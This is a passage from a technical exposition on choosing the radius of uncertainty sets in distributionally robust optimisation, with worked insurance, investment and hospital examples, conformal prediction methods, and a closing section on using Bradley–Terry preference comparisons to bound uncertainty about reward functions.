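Suppose the insurer only wants to know whether the average claim is below the price it charges. For a small radius η, the adversary can raise the average by about σ√(2η), where σ is the standard deviation of claims, which is 0.39σ at η = 0.075. The standard error of an average of 200 claims is only 0.071σ, so the insurer is allowing for an error of 5.5 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95 per cent interval.

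The insurer can instead choose the radius that reproduces the ordinary interval. Setting σ√(2η) equal to 1.96σ/√n gives

η = 1.96²/(2n) = 3.84/(2n)

which is 0.0096 for 200 claims. The constant 3.84 is also the 95 per cent value of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, so this is the earlier formula with one unknown quantity in place of 19. The radius is about an eighth as large, and the allowance for error falls by almost two thirds.

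By the chi-squared approximation, this smaller ball contains the true distribution in only about one in 13,000 samples. It still bounds the average claim because sampling errors can point in 19 independent directions, and only one of them changes the average.

The smaller radius is valid under narrower conditions:

- The claims must be independent draws from one distribution with a finite variance.
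- The sample must be large enough for its average to be roughly normal, which a few enormous claims would prevent.
- The insurer must have settled on the policy before looking at the data. If it compares ten policies and picks the most profitable, it can divide the 5 per cent among them. This raises the constant to 7.88 and the radius to 0.020, still about a quarter of 0.075.

Searching over a continuous range, such as possible prices, does little harm when the sample is large and expected profit varies smoothly with a single peak. The price that does best in the sample is then close to the truly best one, and the search changes expected profit by an amount proportional to 1/n. This is small compared with the 1/√n error in the average, so 3.84 remains approximately right.

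The constant also counts errors in both directions. An insurer who worries only about underestimating claims can use 2.71, for a radius of 0.0068.

Covering the whole distribution makes more sense for someone who will use the same data for many decisions. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026) make this distinction in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, noting that a set tailored to one optimisation problem can support a high-confidence guarantee for that problem without containing the true distribution with the same confidence.

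### Confidence levels and detection errors

In the example of the safe and risky options, a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the risky option's mean is 1.5 − 1.645/√n, where n is the number of observations. The bound exceeds the safe payoff of 1 once there are at least 11 observations, whereas a detection-error threshold of 0.10 requires 27.

The "10 per cent" convention for detection error is much stricter than the "5 per cent" convention for a one-sided bound. The likelihood-ratio test puts its dividing line halfway between the two means, so a detection error of p allows a shift twice as large as a one-sided bound with error rate p does, and a radius η four times as large. A detection error of 0.10 corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of about 99.5 per cent, and 0.20 to about 95.4 per cent.

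| Criterion | Shift allowed, in standard errors | Radius η with 200 observations | Observations needed to choose the risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 95% bound | 1.64 | 0.0068 | 11 |
| Detection error of 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.0071 | 12 |
| Two-sided 95% interval | 1.96 | 0.0096 | 16 |
| Detection error of 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.0164 | 27 |
| 95% coverage of a 20-outcome distribution | 5.49 | 0.0754 | about 121 |

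The last row assumes the risky payoff has 20 possible values. With more values, the radius would grow, because the ball has to allow for errors in more directions. The detection-error radius would stay the same, because the test compares the baseline with only one alternative.

By the earlier Bayesian calculation, the chance that the risky mean is below 1 is just under 5 per cent after 11 observations and about half a per cent after 27. The wait under the 95 per cent bound is therefore easier to defend. Economists who use 0.10 may not realise how demanding that value is by ordinary statistical standards.

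### Wasserstein balls

Relative entropy ignores how far apart outcomes are. If the insurer has seen a claim of £10,000 but none of £10,100 or £10 million, then moving some probability from the first amount to the second counts the same as moving it to the third. The *Wasserstein distance* takes account of the gaps between amounts. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

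W(Q, P) = min E‖x − y‖

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing outcomes x from Q with outcomes y from P.

Lowering every payoff of the risky option by ε shifts its distribution by a Wasserstein distance of ε, so the worst-case mean over a ball of radius ε is 1.5 − ε. The decision maker switches to the safe option when ε is above 0.5. The standard deviation doesn't appear in this calculation, but it affects how much data a given radius requires.

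Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, sets out the standard radius, which rests on a result by Fournier and Guillin. For a large enough sample of outcomes with d dimensions, it is

ε = [log(c₁/α) / (c₂n)]^(1/max(d, 2))

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how quickly the tails of the distribution fall off. The formula doesn't apply to heavy-tailed outcomes.

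In one dimension, the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but in d > 2 dimensions it shrinks only as n^(−1/d). To see why, suppose the true distribution is uniform over a d-dimensional unit cube. Each of the n sample points has to supply the probability for a region of volume 1/n, which is about n^(−1/d) across. Even if the points were perfectly spaced, probability would have to move roughly that far to fill the gaps between them.

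For an investor choosing among ten shares, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/10), which is 0.50 after 1,000 observations and 0.25 after a million. Halving the radius therefore takes 1,024 times as much data. But the error in the average return of any one portfolio shrinks as 1/√n, which is a factor of about 32 between 1,000 observations and a million. An investor who insists on covering the joint distribution of all ten returns may therefore reject portfolios that the data support well.

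A decision maker who knows more about how the outcomes arise can avoid some of this caution. In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) consider variables linked by known equations, each with its own independent noise. Their ambiguity set contains only distributions that the same equations could produce with different noise, and they report that its radius shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension. This result requires the extra assumption that the equations are right and no hidden cause affects several variables.

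The constants are also difficult to set because they depend on features of the unknown distribution. Papagoudis and Boskos replace them with simulation. They assume a family of possible distributions, simulate many samples from each, and measure how far each sample falls from the distribution that produced it. They then choose the smallest radius that gives the desired coverage for every distribution they simulate.

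Their example places two fire stations in a long, narrow city, using 100 recorded incidents for each decision. One method uses an ordinary Wasserstein ball. The other divides the city into three zones and limits how far the adversary can move the incidents in each, so it can't use the whole allowance in one neighbourhood. At 70 per cent coverage, the zoned set gave a lower true expected distance to incidents than the ball in 93 per cent of trials for one station and 68 per cent for the other. The assumed family included the true distribution, which a real planner couldn't count on.

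### Coverage without a model

*Conformal prediction* gives coverage without requiring constants or a model of the data. It assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. After 19 payoffs from the risky option, the next one is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a one in 20 chance of being the lowest. The lowest payoff so far is therefore a 95 per cent lower bound on the next one, whatever the distribution.

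For predictions, the usual version is *split conformal prediction*. An analyst fits a model on one part of the data, then scores each case in a separate calibration sample by how badly the model's prediction missed. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold. A poor model makes the set larger, but the 90 per cent coverage still holds.

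This coverage is an average over possible calibration samples, and a particular sample may do worse. To make coverage hold for most samples, the analyst can raise the threshold. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the conformal way of doing this with a Wasserstein ball. Let β be the acceptable chance of an unlucky calibration sample. One conformal method moves from the 90th percentile of the scores to a percentile higher by √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). The Wasserstein method keeps the 90th percentile and adds a radius to its value. In the units of the score, the two corrections are

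conformal: about √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) / f

Wasserstein: √(ln(2/β)/(2n)) / m

where f is the density of scores near the 90th percentile and m is the lowest density anywhere in their range. The Wasserstein formula uses a stricter distance than the one above, based on the longest journey any probability has to make instead of the average.

Since m can't exceed f, the Wasserstein correction is never smaller than the conformal one in large samples. With 1,000 cases and β = 0.05, the conformal correction is 0.039 and the Wasserstein correction is 0.043 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. For normally distributed scores, the conformal correction is about 0.22 standard deviations, but the Wasserstein formula gives no finite radius because the density falls towards zero in the tails.

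An analyst can convert the conformal correction into a radius and use it as a starting point, but Long and colleagues caution that it isn't a valid Wasserstein radius. The correction controls one percentile of the scores, and a ball of that radius may not contain the scores' whole distribution. The insurer's problem has the same gap, between 0.0096 and 0.075.

Long and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 possible labels, calibrating on 1,000 images in each of 1,000 trials. Split conformal prediction covered the right label 90.1 per cent of the time on average, with 1.8 labels per set, but it met the 90 per cent target in only 54.7 per cent of trials. An exact correction met the target in 90.4 per cent of trials, with 2.0 labels per set. A Wasserstein correction with a hand-picked radius of 0.03 met it in 96.5 per cent, but in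 6 per cent of trials its sets contained all 1,000 labels. The exact correction was clearly the better choice here. Long and colleagues found the Wasserstein approach more useful with small samples or heavy tails, though it has no formal guarantee when the radius is tuned.

Covering the next outcome is still different from covering its distribution. If the risky payoffs are normal, the conformal lower bound on the next payoff settles near −0.14 as data accumulate. Someone who compared that bound with the safe payoff of 1 would never take the risky option, even if they were certain that its mean was 1.5. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) show the same problem more generally: if the ambiguity set contains every distribution confined to the conformal region, the worst-case expected cost equals the cost of the worst outcome in the region.

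They also point out that one observation per context isn't enough for a distribution-free guarantee that such a set contains the true distribution. Two patients with identical records may respond to a drug with different probabilities, and a doctor sees only one response from each. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Conformal-DRO*, get a guarantee for this situation by making the set looser. Suppose a conformal region misses the next patient's outcome at most 1 per cent of the time. Then the probability of a miss under each patient's own distribution averages at most 1 per cent across patients and calibration samples. By Markov's inequality, this probability exceeds 10 per cent in at most a tenth of cases. The set of all distributions that put at most 10 per cent of their probability outside the region therefore contains the next patient's distribution with probability at least 0.9.

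The looseness lets the adversary put that 10 per cent on the worst outcome. Zhang and Zhu limit this by combining several nested regions and penalising the adversary more for probability placed further out. Unlike a ball around the population average, their set doesn't shrink to a point as data accumulate. This is reasonable, since observing more patients won't tell us how the next one differs from the average.

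### Balls around a fitted model

The empirical distribution is a poor baseline when the decision depends on current conditions, such as the weather or the season, because few past observations will match them. A fitted model can predict the whole distribution of outcomes for those conditions. Guo proves that the coverage guarantee holds around any baseline if the radius reflects how far that baseline tends to be from the truth. One way to calibrate the radius is to apply split conformal prediction to the model's errors on earlier problems. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, learned and calibrated sets were sometimes more reliable, but didn't consistently have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

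A fitted model also brings a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose the model assumes that the risky option's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, when the true figure is 2. Even if the mean, which is all that matters for this choice, is estimated perfectly, the Wasserstein distance between the model and the truth is about 0.80. A ball that covers the truth must therefore have a radius of at least 0.80. Any radius above 0.5 overturns the risky choice, so the decision maker would take the safe option however much data they collected.

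Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to remove this floor by correcting the model instead of refitting it. They check where actual outcomes fall among the model's predicted percentiles. If 20 per cent of outcomes land above the predicted 90th percentile, the model's upper tail is too thin, and the method stretches it. It applies the same correction to every distribution in the ball, which changes the ball's shape as well as its centre. For outcomes with a bounded range Δ, a valid radius is

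ε = Δ [r + √(log(4/α)/(2m))]

where r bounds the error in the estimated percentiles and m is the number of scenarios simulated from the model. Both terms shrink towards zero with more data and more computing, so the floor disappears. The radius can still be substantial. With α = 0.10, 1,000 scenarios and outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, the simulation term alone is about two hours.

Zhou and colleagues compared the method with refitting on four kinds of simulated error. When only the model's mean was wrong, refitting performed as well in large samples. When the variance or tails were wrong, the corrected sets led to lower regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best decision in hindsight or under the true distribution. The advantage was largest when the model missed a rare group of very high outcomes.

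Zhou and colleagues also used records of power cuts in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024, fitting a model to the first three years and then making monthly decisions about how many resources to buy. The corrected methods had lower and more stable regret over most of the period, including for the longest cuts. One of these methods used the corrected model with no worst-case protection, so part of the improvement came from a better baseline. They also chose the radii by checking coverage on separate or recent data, so these results are stronger evidence for the correction than for the formula.

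### Data from the distribution that matters

All of these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the data, or to future cases exchangeable with past ones. A 95 per cent ball around last year's claims has 95 per cent coverage of last year's distribution, but raising the level to 99 per cent does not specifically protect against a change in the law that makes claims larger. In the ImageNet experiments, Long and colleagues calibrated on clean images and tested on images with added noise. Split conformal coverage fell from its 90 per cent target to 87 per cent at the mildest noise level and to 50 per cent at the most severe.

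An analyst can enlarge the set by an allowance for future data that differ from the calibration data. Long and colleagues did this for corrupted images, with an allowance chosen to suit the mildest level of corruption. Their method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of corruption tested, but lost it as the corruption got worse. The calibration data do not show how different future images will be, so the size of the allowance has to come from other evidence or from judgement.

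Sometimes the decision itself changes the distribution. A company that runs charging stations for electric cars will see different demand at different prices, and its records cover only the prices it has tried. For this case, Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, give a radius with two parts. One part reflects the limited number of observations at each tried price and shrinks as they accumulate. The other is proportional to the largest gap between any available price and the nearest tried one. If the company has charged only 30p and 50p per unit, more customers at those prices won't reduce the part of the radius that comes from not having tried 40p. The company also has to assume a limit on how quickly demand can change with price, because sales at the tried prices can't establish one.

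## Setting the size by the quality of the resulting decisions

A detection-error threshold or a confidence level fixes the radius before anyone sees how the decisions perform. The decision maker could instead try several radii and keep the one whose decisions perform best. With *held-out validation*, they set aside part of the data, compute the robust decision at each radius from the rest, and score those decisions on the held-out part. *Cross-validation* repeats this with a different part held out each time and averages the scores. Machine-learning researchers routinely tune their models this way.

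The usual score is the average payoff. In the all-or-nothing choice between the safe payoff of 1 and the risky option, a small radius leads to the risky option and a large one to the safe option. A small radius therefore scores higher if the held-out risky payoffs average more than 1, and a large radius scores higher if they average less. The decision maker ends up with whichever option has the higher held-out average, so the robust rule's uncertainty set contributes nothing.

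Validation has more to work with when the decision can vary by degrees. Suppose the decision maker can buy any amount x of the risky option, but large amounts cost more to manage. If Y is the risky payoff, the total payoff is

1 + x(Y − 1) − x²/4

Buying nothing gives the safe payoff of 1. If Y has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, buying x gives a total with a mean of 1 + x/2 − x²/4 and a variance of x². The mean is highest at x = 1. With a robustness penalty of θ, the robust rule subtracts x²/(2θ) from the mean, so the optimal purchase falls to x = θ/(θ + 2).

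| θ | Amount bought | Mean payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.00 | 1.250 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.248 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.243 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.230 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.188 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.139 | 0.11 |

Going from no robustness to θ = 10 removes 31 per cent of the variance and costs only 0.007 in mean payoff.

### Why a little robustness is cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, prove that this pattern is general. Let M(x) and V(x) be the mean and variance of the payoff from decision x, and let x₀ be the decision with the highest mean. When θ is large, the penalised value of any decision is close to M(x) − V(x)/(2θ), the formula that is exact for normal payoffs. The robust decision therefore satisfies

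M′(x) = V′(x)/(2θ)

At the peak, M′ is zero, so close to it M′(x) is about M″(x₀)(x − x₀). Writing V′ and M″ for their values at x₀, the robust decision moves away from x₀ by about V′/(2θM″). Since the variance has a slope at x₀, it changes by V′ times this movement. The mean is flat there, so it changes only by half of M″ times the movement squared:

change in variance ≈ V′²/(2θM″)

change in mean ≈ V′²/(8θ²M″)

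Both are negative because M″ is negative. The variance falls by an amount proportional to 1/θ and the mean by an amount proportional to 1/θ², so the first bit of caution reduces the variance while barely lowering the mean. The argument requires a smooth payoff with its peak inside the permitted range. It doesn't apply to an all-or-nothing choice, and Gotoh and colleagues note that limits on the decision can make the trade-off between variance and mean less favourable.

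The variance of utility measures how fragile its mean is, so reducing it matters even to people who don't mind ups and downs. When θ is large, meaning there is little distrust, the adversary's likelihood ratio is about 1 − (U − E[U])/θ, which lowers expected utility by about V/θ, where V is the variance. For the same θ, a decision with twice the variance therefore loses twice as much expected utility.

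The derivation assumes that the decision maker knows M and V. In practice, they estimate the decision from n observations, so it varies from sample to sample. Because M curves downwards, this variation lowers the mean payoff by an amount proportional to 1/n. Robustness can make this loss slightly larger or smaller. When the loss is smaller, the robust decision can have a higher average payoff on new data than the decision that was best on the old data. Researchers had observed this in several applications without fully explaining it.

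Someone who tunes the radius on average payoff alone looks for this small effect and ignores the larger one. Differences in average payoff are also hard to measure. In the table, it would take about 2,300 held-out observations for the gap between the mean payoffs at θ = 10 and at infinite θ to reach two standard errors.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

Gotoh and colleagues recommend choosing θ from a curve of mean against variance, which they call the robust mean-variance frontier. Their procedure needs a data set of n outcomes, a payoff function and a list of values of θ.

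1. Draw n outcomes at random from the data set, with replacement, to imitate a new sample. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
2. Compute the robust decision from that sample for each θ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of each decision's payoff over the original data.
4. Repeat many times. For each θ, average the means and the variances, then add the variance of the means across samples to the average variance.
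5. Plot the results and pick a point.

They pick the point by eye, near where extra caution starts to reduce the mean payoff much more for each unit of variance it removes. The theory supports the shape of the curve for large samples and large θ but gives no guarantee for a particular sample.

They tried it on monthly returns from ten US industry portfolios, using 50 months of data up to June 1972. The curve suggested a θ between 0.2 and 0.5. Tuning on the mean alone would have resulted in no robustness, while ambiguity sets with 90, 95 and 99 per cent confidence all corresponded to a θ of about 0.03. In three later periods of 50 months, the high-confidence portfolios had low variance but substantially lower mean utility. The insurer who covered the whole distribution of claims was overcautious in the same way.

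The evidence comes from one training period, and a more cautious investor could reasonably choose a θ below 0.1. The frontier shows the mean payoff lost at each level of caution, but the investor still has to decide how much to give up for lower variance.

### Guarantees for a set of any size

Zhou and Zhu (2026) draw a different curve, with a guarantee, in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*. An earlier method, conformal risk control, starts with an acceptable average loss and finds a set size that achieves it. Their inverse version starts with the set size and gives an upper limit on the average loss.

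The inputs are n past cases with known outcomes, a cost function, and a family of uncertainty sets that grow with a size parameter. These sets contain outcomes instead of distributions. For each size, the analyst computes the robust decision in every past case and records two losses. One is a miss, which is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. The other is the decision's regret, judged in hindsight. If B is the largest value a loss can take, the estimate for either loss is

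(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1)

The formula assigns the next case the maximum possible loss. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss in the next case equals the expected average over all n + 1 cases, and the formula never understates that average. With 99 past cases, an average regret of £40 and a maximum possible regret of £1,000, the estimate is £49.60.

The estimate is guaranteed to be high enough only on average over possible sets of past cases, so any one estimate may be too low. For independent cases, Zhou and Zhu also give a margin that makes the limit hold with a chosen probability. At 95 per cent, the margin in this example is about £155, which raises the limit to roughly £205. A firm that needs this assurance for its single set of records would have to collect much more data or accept a very loose limit.

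The guarantee also assumes that the analyst fixed the size in advance. Picking an attractive point from the curve brings back the optimiser's curse. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the past cases at random, using one half to draw the curve and the other to re-estimate the losses at the chosen size.

Zhou and Zhu tested the method on four standard problems, including stock ordering and finding the shortest route, with up to 50 past cases. Its limits held more often than plain averages did. Given a stated preference between misses and regret, it produced sizes close to the best ones, while three conventional ways of achieving a 5 per cent miss rate led to high regret. That comparison favours the new method, since the conventional ones don't account for regret. The guarantee doesn't strictly apply in some of the experiments, because they set B to the largest loss in the data, which a later loss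 could exceed.

Treating the curve as a trade-off requires assuming that a larger set never lowers the expected cost. Under that assumption, anyone who cares only about average regret should choose a set of size zero. The only reason to choose a larger set is to have fewer misses, so the choice of size depends on whether misses are worth avoiding.

### Robustness without coverage

Many outcomes that fall outside the uncertainty set are harmless. For example, if claims are lower than anything in an insurer's set, the insurer makes more money. *Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the coverage requirement with a requirement on losses. Each decision comes with a *risk certificate*, which is a stated limit on its loss, and the decision's *robustness* is the probability that the loss stays within that limit.

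When the certificate is the worst loss in the set, 90 per cent coverage ensures at least 90 per cent robustness. The robustness is often higher, because outcomes outside the set can also cause losses below the certificate. In an example with two assets, a circular set with 90 per cent coverage had 98 per cent robustness and a certificate of 1.93. Another set with only 56 per cent coverage still had the required 90 per cent robustness, and its certificate was 1.25.

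The method takes past cases, a loss function, a target such as 90 per cent, and a family of sets with adjustable parameters, such as boxes or ellipsoids. It looks for the parameters that give the lowest average certificate while keeping the loss within the certificate in at least the target share of past cases. The share achieved jumps as the parameters change, so Hu and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. They then alternate between adjusting the parameters to lower the certificate and raising a penalty whenever robustness falls short. For the exact version of the problem, they prove that robustness on new cases falls short of the target by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

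A further step gives an exact guarantee for exchangeable data. The analyst fits the shape of the set on some of the cases and reserves the rest for calibration. For a new case, they add each possible outcome in turn to the calibration cases and find the smallest set size that achieves the target robustness in the enlarged group. They keep the outcome if its loss at that size is within the certificate. The final decision is the maximin choice over the outcomes they kept.

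Hu and colleagues used daily returns of US stocks from 2012 to 2020 to compare the basic method with two that require coverage. One chooses the set's size by conformal prediction, and the other also trains the set to lower the certificate. The table shows the results for a 90 per cent coverage target.

| Method | Shape of set | Certified limit on daily loss (%) | Average daily return (%) | Robustness (%) |
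|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness control | ellipsoid | 1.03 | 0.077 | 90.8 |
| Conformal coverage | ellipsoid | 6.35 | 0.069 | 99.9 |
| Coverage with training | ellipsoid | 5.00 | 0.071 | 98.6 |
| Robustness control | box | 1.16 | 0.055 | 90.9 |
| Conformal coverage | box | 3.79 | 0.051 | 99.9 |
| Coverage with training | box | 2.13 | 0.046 | 96.7 |

The certified limits are much tighter, but average returns differ by less than 0.01 percentage points a day between methods using the same shape. Robustness control would therefore greatly benefit a bank that must hold capital against its certified losses, but would make little difference to an investor who cares only about returns.

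### Who should use prediction sets

The waste in these results comes from the shape of the sets, not from the coverage requirement. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision maker who wants a guarantee on the utility of each decision. In each case x, they take an action a(x) and state a utility v(x). The utility they get must be at least v(x) with probability 1 − α, and they want v(x) to be as high as possible on average. In finance, such a guaranteed level is called *value at risk*.

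Kiyani and colleagues prove that this person loses nothing by working with prediction sets and maximin. Suppose the person has found the best possible a(x) and v(x), and for each case collects all the outcomes under which a(x) gives at least v(x). The guarantee requires this set to contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The maximin action over the set guarantees at least v(x), since a(x) already does. So a set with ordinary coverage leads to a decision as good as the best one. The set includes every harmless outcome, however extreme, and a circle or a box usually can't do that without including harmful ones too.

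They also show that maximin is the right rule for someone who knows only the prediction set. If α is below 0.5, no other way of turning sets into actions has a better guarantee under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage. For someone who maximises expected utility, the counterpart of the prediction set is a calibrated probability forecast, and the best response is to act as if the forecast were correct.

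In their theory, the best sets can have different coverage for different patients. For a patient x and a coverage level t, let q(x, t) be the highest utility that some treatment guarantees with probability t. The optimal t maximises q(x, t) + βt, where β is the same for all patients and just large enough to make average coverage 1 − α. Coverage is therefore higher for patients whose guaranteed utility falls little as t rises. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, applies this to the predictions of any existing model and keeps the 1 − α guarantee in finite samples. In tests that included medical diagnosis, it gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at each level of risk.

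Whether this is a sensible goal depends on the decision. Like the conformal bound on the next payoff, it can mean refusing the risky option even when its mean is known. That is reasonable for someone who will face the choice once and needs a dependable result, but someone who will face it a thousand times would give up a lot of payoff. Value at risk also does not take into account how bad the worst 5 per cent of outcomes are, so a treatment that cures 96 per cent of patients and kills the rest would rank above one that almost completely cures every patient.

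### Stating a target instead of a size

In *robust satisficing*, the decision maker sets a target payoff they would be content with. One version, which Gotoh and colleagues attribute to Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2012), chooses the decision that still reaches this target under the largest possible radius.

In the original choice between the safe and risky options, the target determines which one to choose. The safe option meets any target up to 1 however wrong the model is, and only the risky option can meet a target between 1 and 1.5. When the decision maker can buy any amount, a target T between 1 and 1.25 leads them to buy 2√(T − 1), which tolerates an error of 0.5 − √(T − 1) in the risky mean. With a target of 1.0625, they buy 0.5 and tolerate an error of 0.25. Someone who used maximin and allowed for an error of 0.25 would also buy 0.5. Each target in this range corresponds to one radius,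 so satisficing still requires choosing a size.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) proposed another version, which lets the payoff fall below the target when the model is wrong and minimises the shortfall per unit of error. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that, under fairly common convexity conditions, this version also has a solution that is the maximin decision for some radius. In their example of choosing where to build a delivery hub, accepting a cost 4 per cent above the best-guess minimum was equivalent to choosing a radius of 0.1.

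Choosing a target instead of a radius can still help. A firm with debts to pay knows what profit it needs, but probably doesn't know what radius to choose in relative entropy. The rule also shows how large an error the decision can tolerate, which the firm can compare with the size of error it could detect using its data. But if the firm has no particular profit in mind, its target is as arbitrary as a radius would be.

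### Doing reasonably well at every size

Kurtz and van Parys propose a rule for people who can't justify any particular radius. They have in mind machine-learning predictions that are usually accurate but have no useful bound on their errors. A set large enough to be safe makes maximin nearly useless, but nothing justifies choosing a smaller one.

An older alternative to maximin is the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. It measures how far each decision falls short of the best decision for each model in the set, then picks the decision whose largest shortfall is smallest. Economists often recommend it as less pessimistic than maximin, but Kurtz and van Parys found that it can be more optimistic than using no robustness at all. In their hub example, the minimax-regret location had a higher worst-case cost than the best-guess location at every error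 size, and a higher cost even when the prediction was exactly right.

The same thing happens when the decision maker can buy any amount of the risky option. Suppose its mean could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. Someone who ignores this range buys 1 unit. If the mean is 2.5, the best amount is 3, and buying 1 falls short by 1.00. If the mean is 0.5, the best amount is zero, and buying 1 falls short by 0.75. The regret rule makes these shortfalls equal by buying more than 1 unit, so doubt about the mean leads the decision maker to take a larger risk.

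Globalized adversarial regret optimisation, or GARO, leaves out missed gains of this kind. For each error size γ, it compares the decision's worst-case cost with the lowest worst-case cost that any decision could achieve at that size. Kurtz and van Parys call the difference *adversarial regret*. GARO finds the decision x with the smallest α such that

adversarial regret of x at γ ≤ α φ(γ), for every γ in the range

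The user chooses the function φ. If φ is constant, α limits the extra cost in absolute terms. If φ(γ) is the lowest worst-case cost at γ, α limits the extra cost as a proportion of that cost.

The inputs are a prediction, a cost function, a measure of error, a range of error sizes and φ. The analyst divides the range into a grid, solves the ordinary robust problem at each point, and then solves one larger problem with a constraint for every point. If the size of the true error, γ, is within the range, the cost is at most the lowest worst-case cost for an error of that size, plus αφ(γ). This bound is guaranteed, apart from a small allowance for the gaps in the grid. A large α means that no single decision does well across the whole range.

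The table compares the rules when the risky mean could be wrong by up to 1, with φ constant.

| Rule | Amount bought | Mean payoff if the estimate is right | Mean payoff if the risky mean is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GARO | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.86 |

GARO is within 0.14 of the best robust decision at every error size. Its decision still depends on the largest error the user considers, but changes less abruptly than maximin's does. Under maximin, the purchase is zero once the possible error reaches 0.5. Under GARO, it is 0.25 divided by the largest error, so doubling that error from 1 to 2 halves the purchase.

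Kurtz and van Parys also tested GARO on simulated problems of choosing among 50 items with uncertain costs. They report that it balanced average and worst-case performance better than the other rules did. The user still has to choose the range and φ, so the main advantage is that a moderately wrong choice does less damage.

### Decisions scored by the true objective

All of these methods score decisions with a payoff, cost or utility function that the analyst assumes is correct. Validation and the conformal methods also need past outcomes on which to evaluate that function. Satisficing and GARO can be used without past outcomes, but they still need a function that gives the cost of every decision under every model.

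Suppose a hospital cares about its patients' health but scores its discharge policies by how many beds they free. Sending patients home early will do well on held-out records, and validation will favour a small radius. With more records, the hospital could estimate the number of beds freed more precisely, but it still wouldn't see the harm to patients. A 95 per cent guarantee would likewise cover the number of beds freed, not patients' health.

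Using the wrong score would lead to bad decisions under any method of setting the radius. When the hospital chooses the radius by performance, the wrong score also determines how cautious its decisions are, whereas a radius chosen to cover the distribution of patients' recovery times would not depend on the score. To check for this problem, the hospital would need outcomes scored by what it cares about, which it lacks when the objective is in doubt.

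## When the uncertain thing is the objective

The hospital could learn more about its real objective by showing doctors the records of two discharges and asking which one served the patient better. Much of the evidence about objectives comes from comparisons like this. Developers of AI systems, for example, show people two answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choices.

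Whether people's comparisons of outputs can be used to set the size of an uncertainty set depends on the criterion. Setting the size by detection error rates requires a likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under each candidate objective. Coverage requires data from the distribution that the decision will face, and validation requires outcomes scored by the true objective. Comparisons provide a likelihood for the outputs that people have compared, but they usually don't provide the data needed for coverage or validation.

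### A likelihood for preferences

The standard model of these choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A candidate objective is a *reward function* r, which assigns a number to every output. The chance that a person prefers A to B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 0.41 gives 60 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the comparisons, and developers train a reward model by searching for the r that maximizes it.

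Suppose one reward function implies that people prefer answer A to answer B 60 per cent of the time, and a rival implies 50 per cent. After 100 comparisons, the likelihood-ratio test picks the first if A has won at least 56 times. The test is wrong 18 per cent of the time when the first is true and 14 per cent when the rival is. The detection-error probability is the average of the two, about 0.16, and it falls below 0.001 with 1,000 comparisons. If the uncertainty set excludes rivals with a detection-error probability below 0.10, this one drops out after about 160 comparisons. So far, an uncertain objective is no harder to handle than an uncertain payoff, and the earlier simulation procedure would work for larger problems.

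### Outputs nobody has compared

Suppose the two reward functions agree about A and B and differ only about answer C, which nobody has compared with anything. Any set of choices between A and B is equally likely under both functions, so the detection-error probability is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 even after a million such comparisons, whether the functions differ about C by 0.1 or by 1,000. Thresholds of 0.20 and 0.01 both keep the rival in the set, so the criterion doesn't limit the reward a rival can assign to C.

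If rewards have no lower limit, C's worst-case value is minus infinity and the maximin rule never chooses it. If the analyst restricts rewards to a range, C's worst-case value is the bottom of that range. In both cases, the rule's caution comes from the analyst's choice of limits, not from the data.

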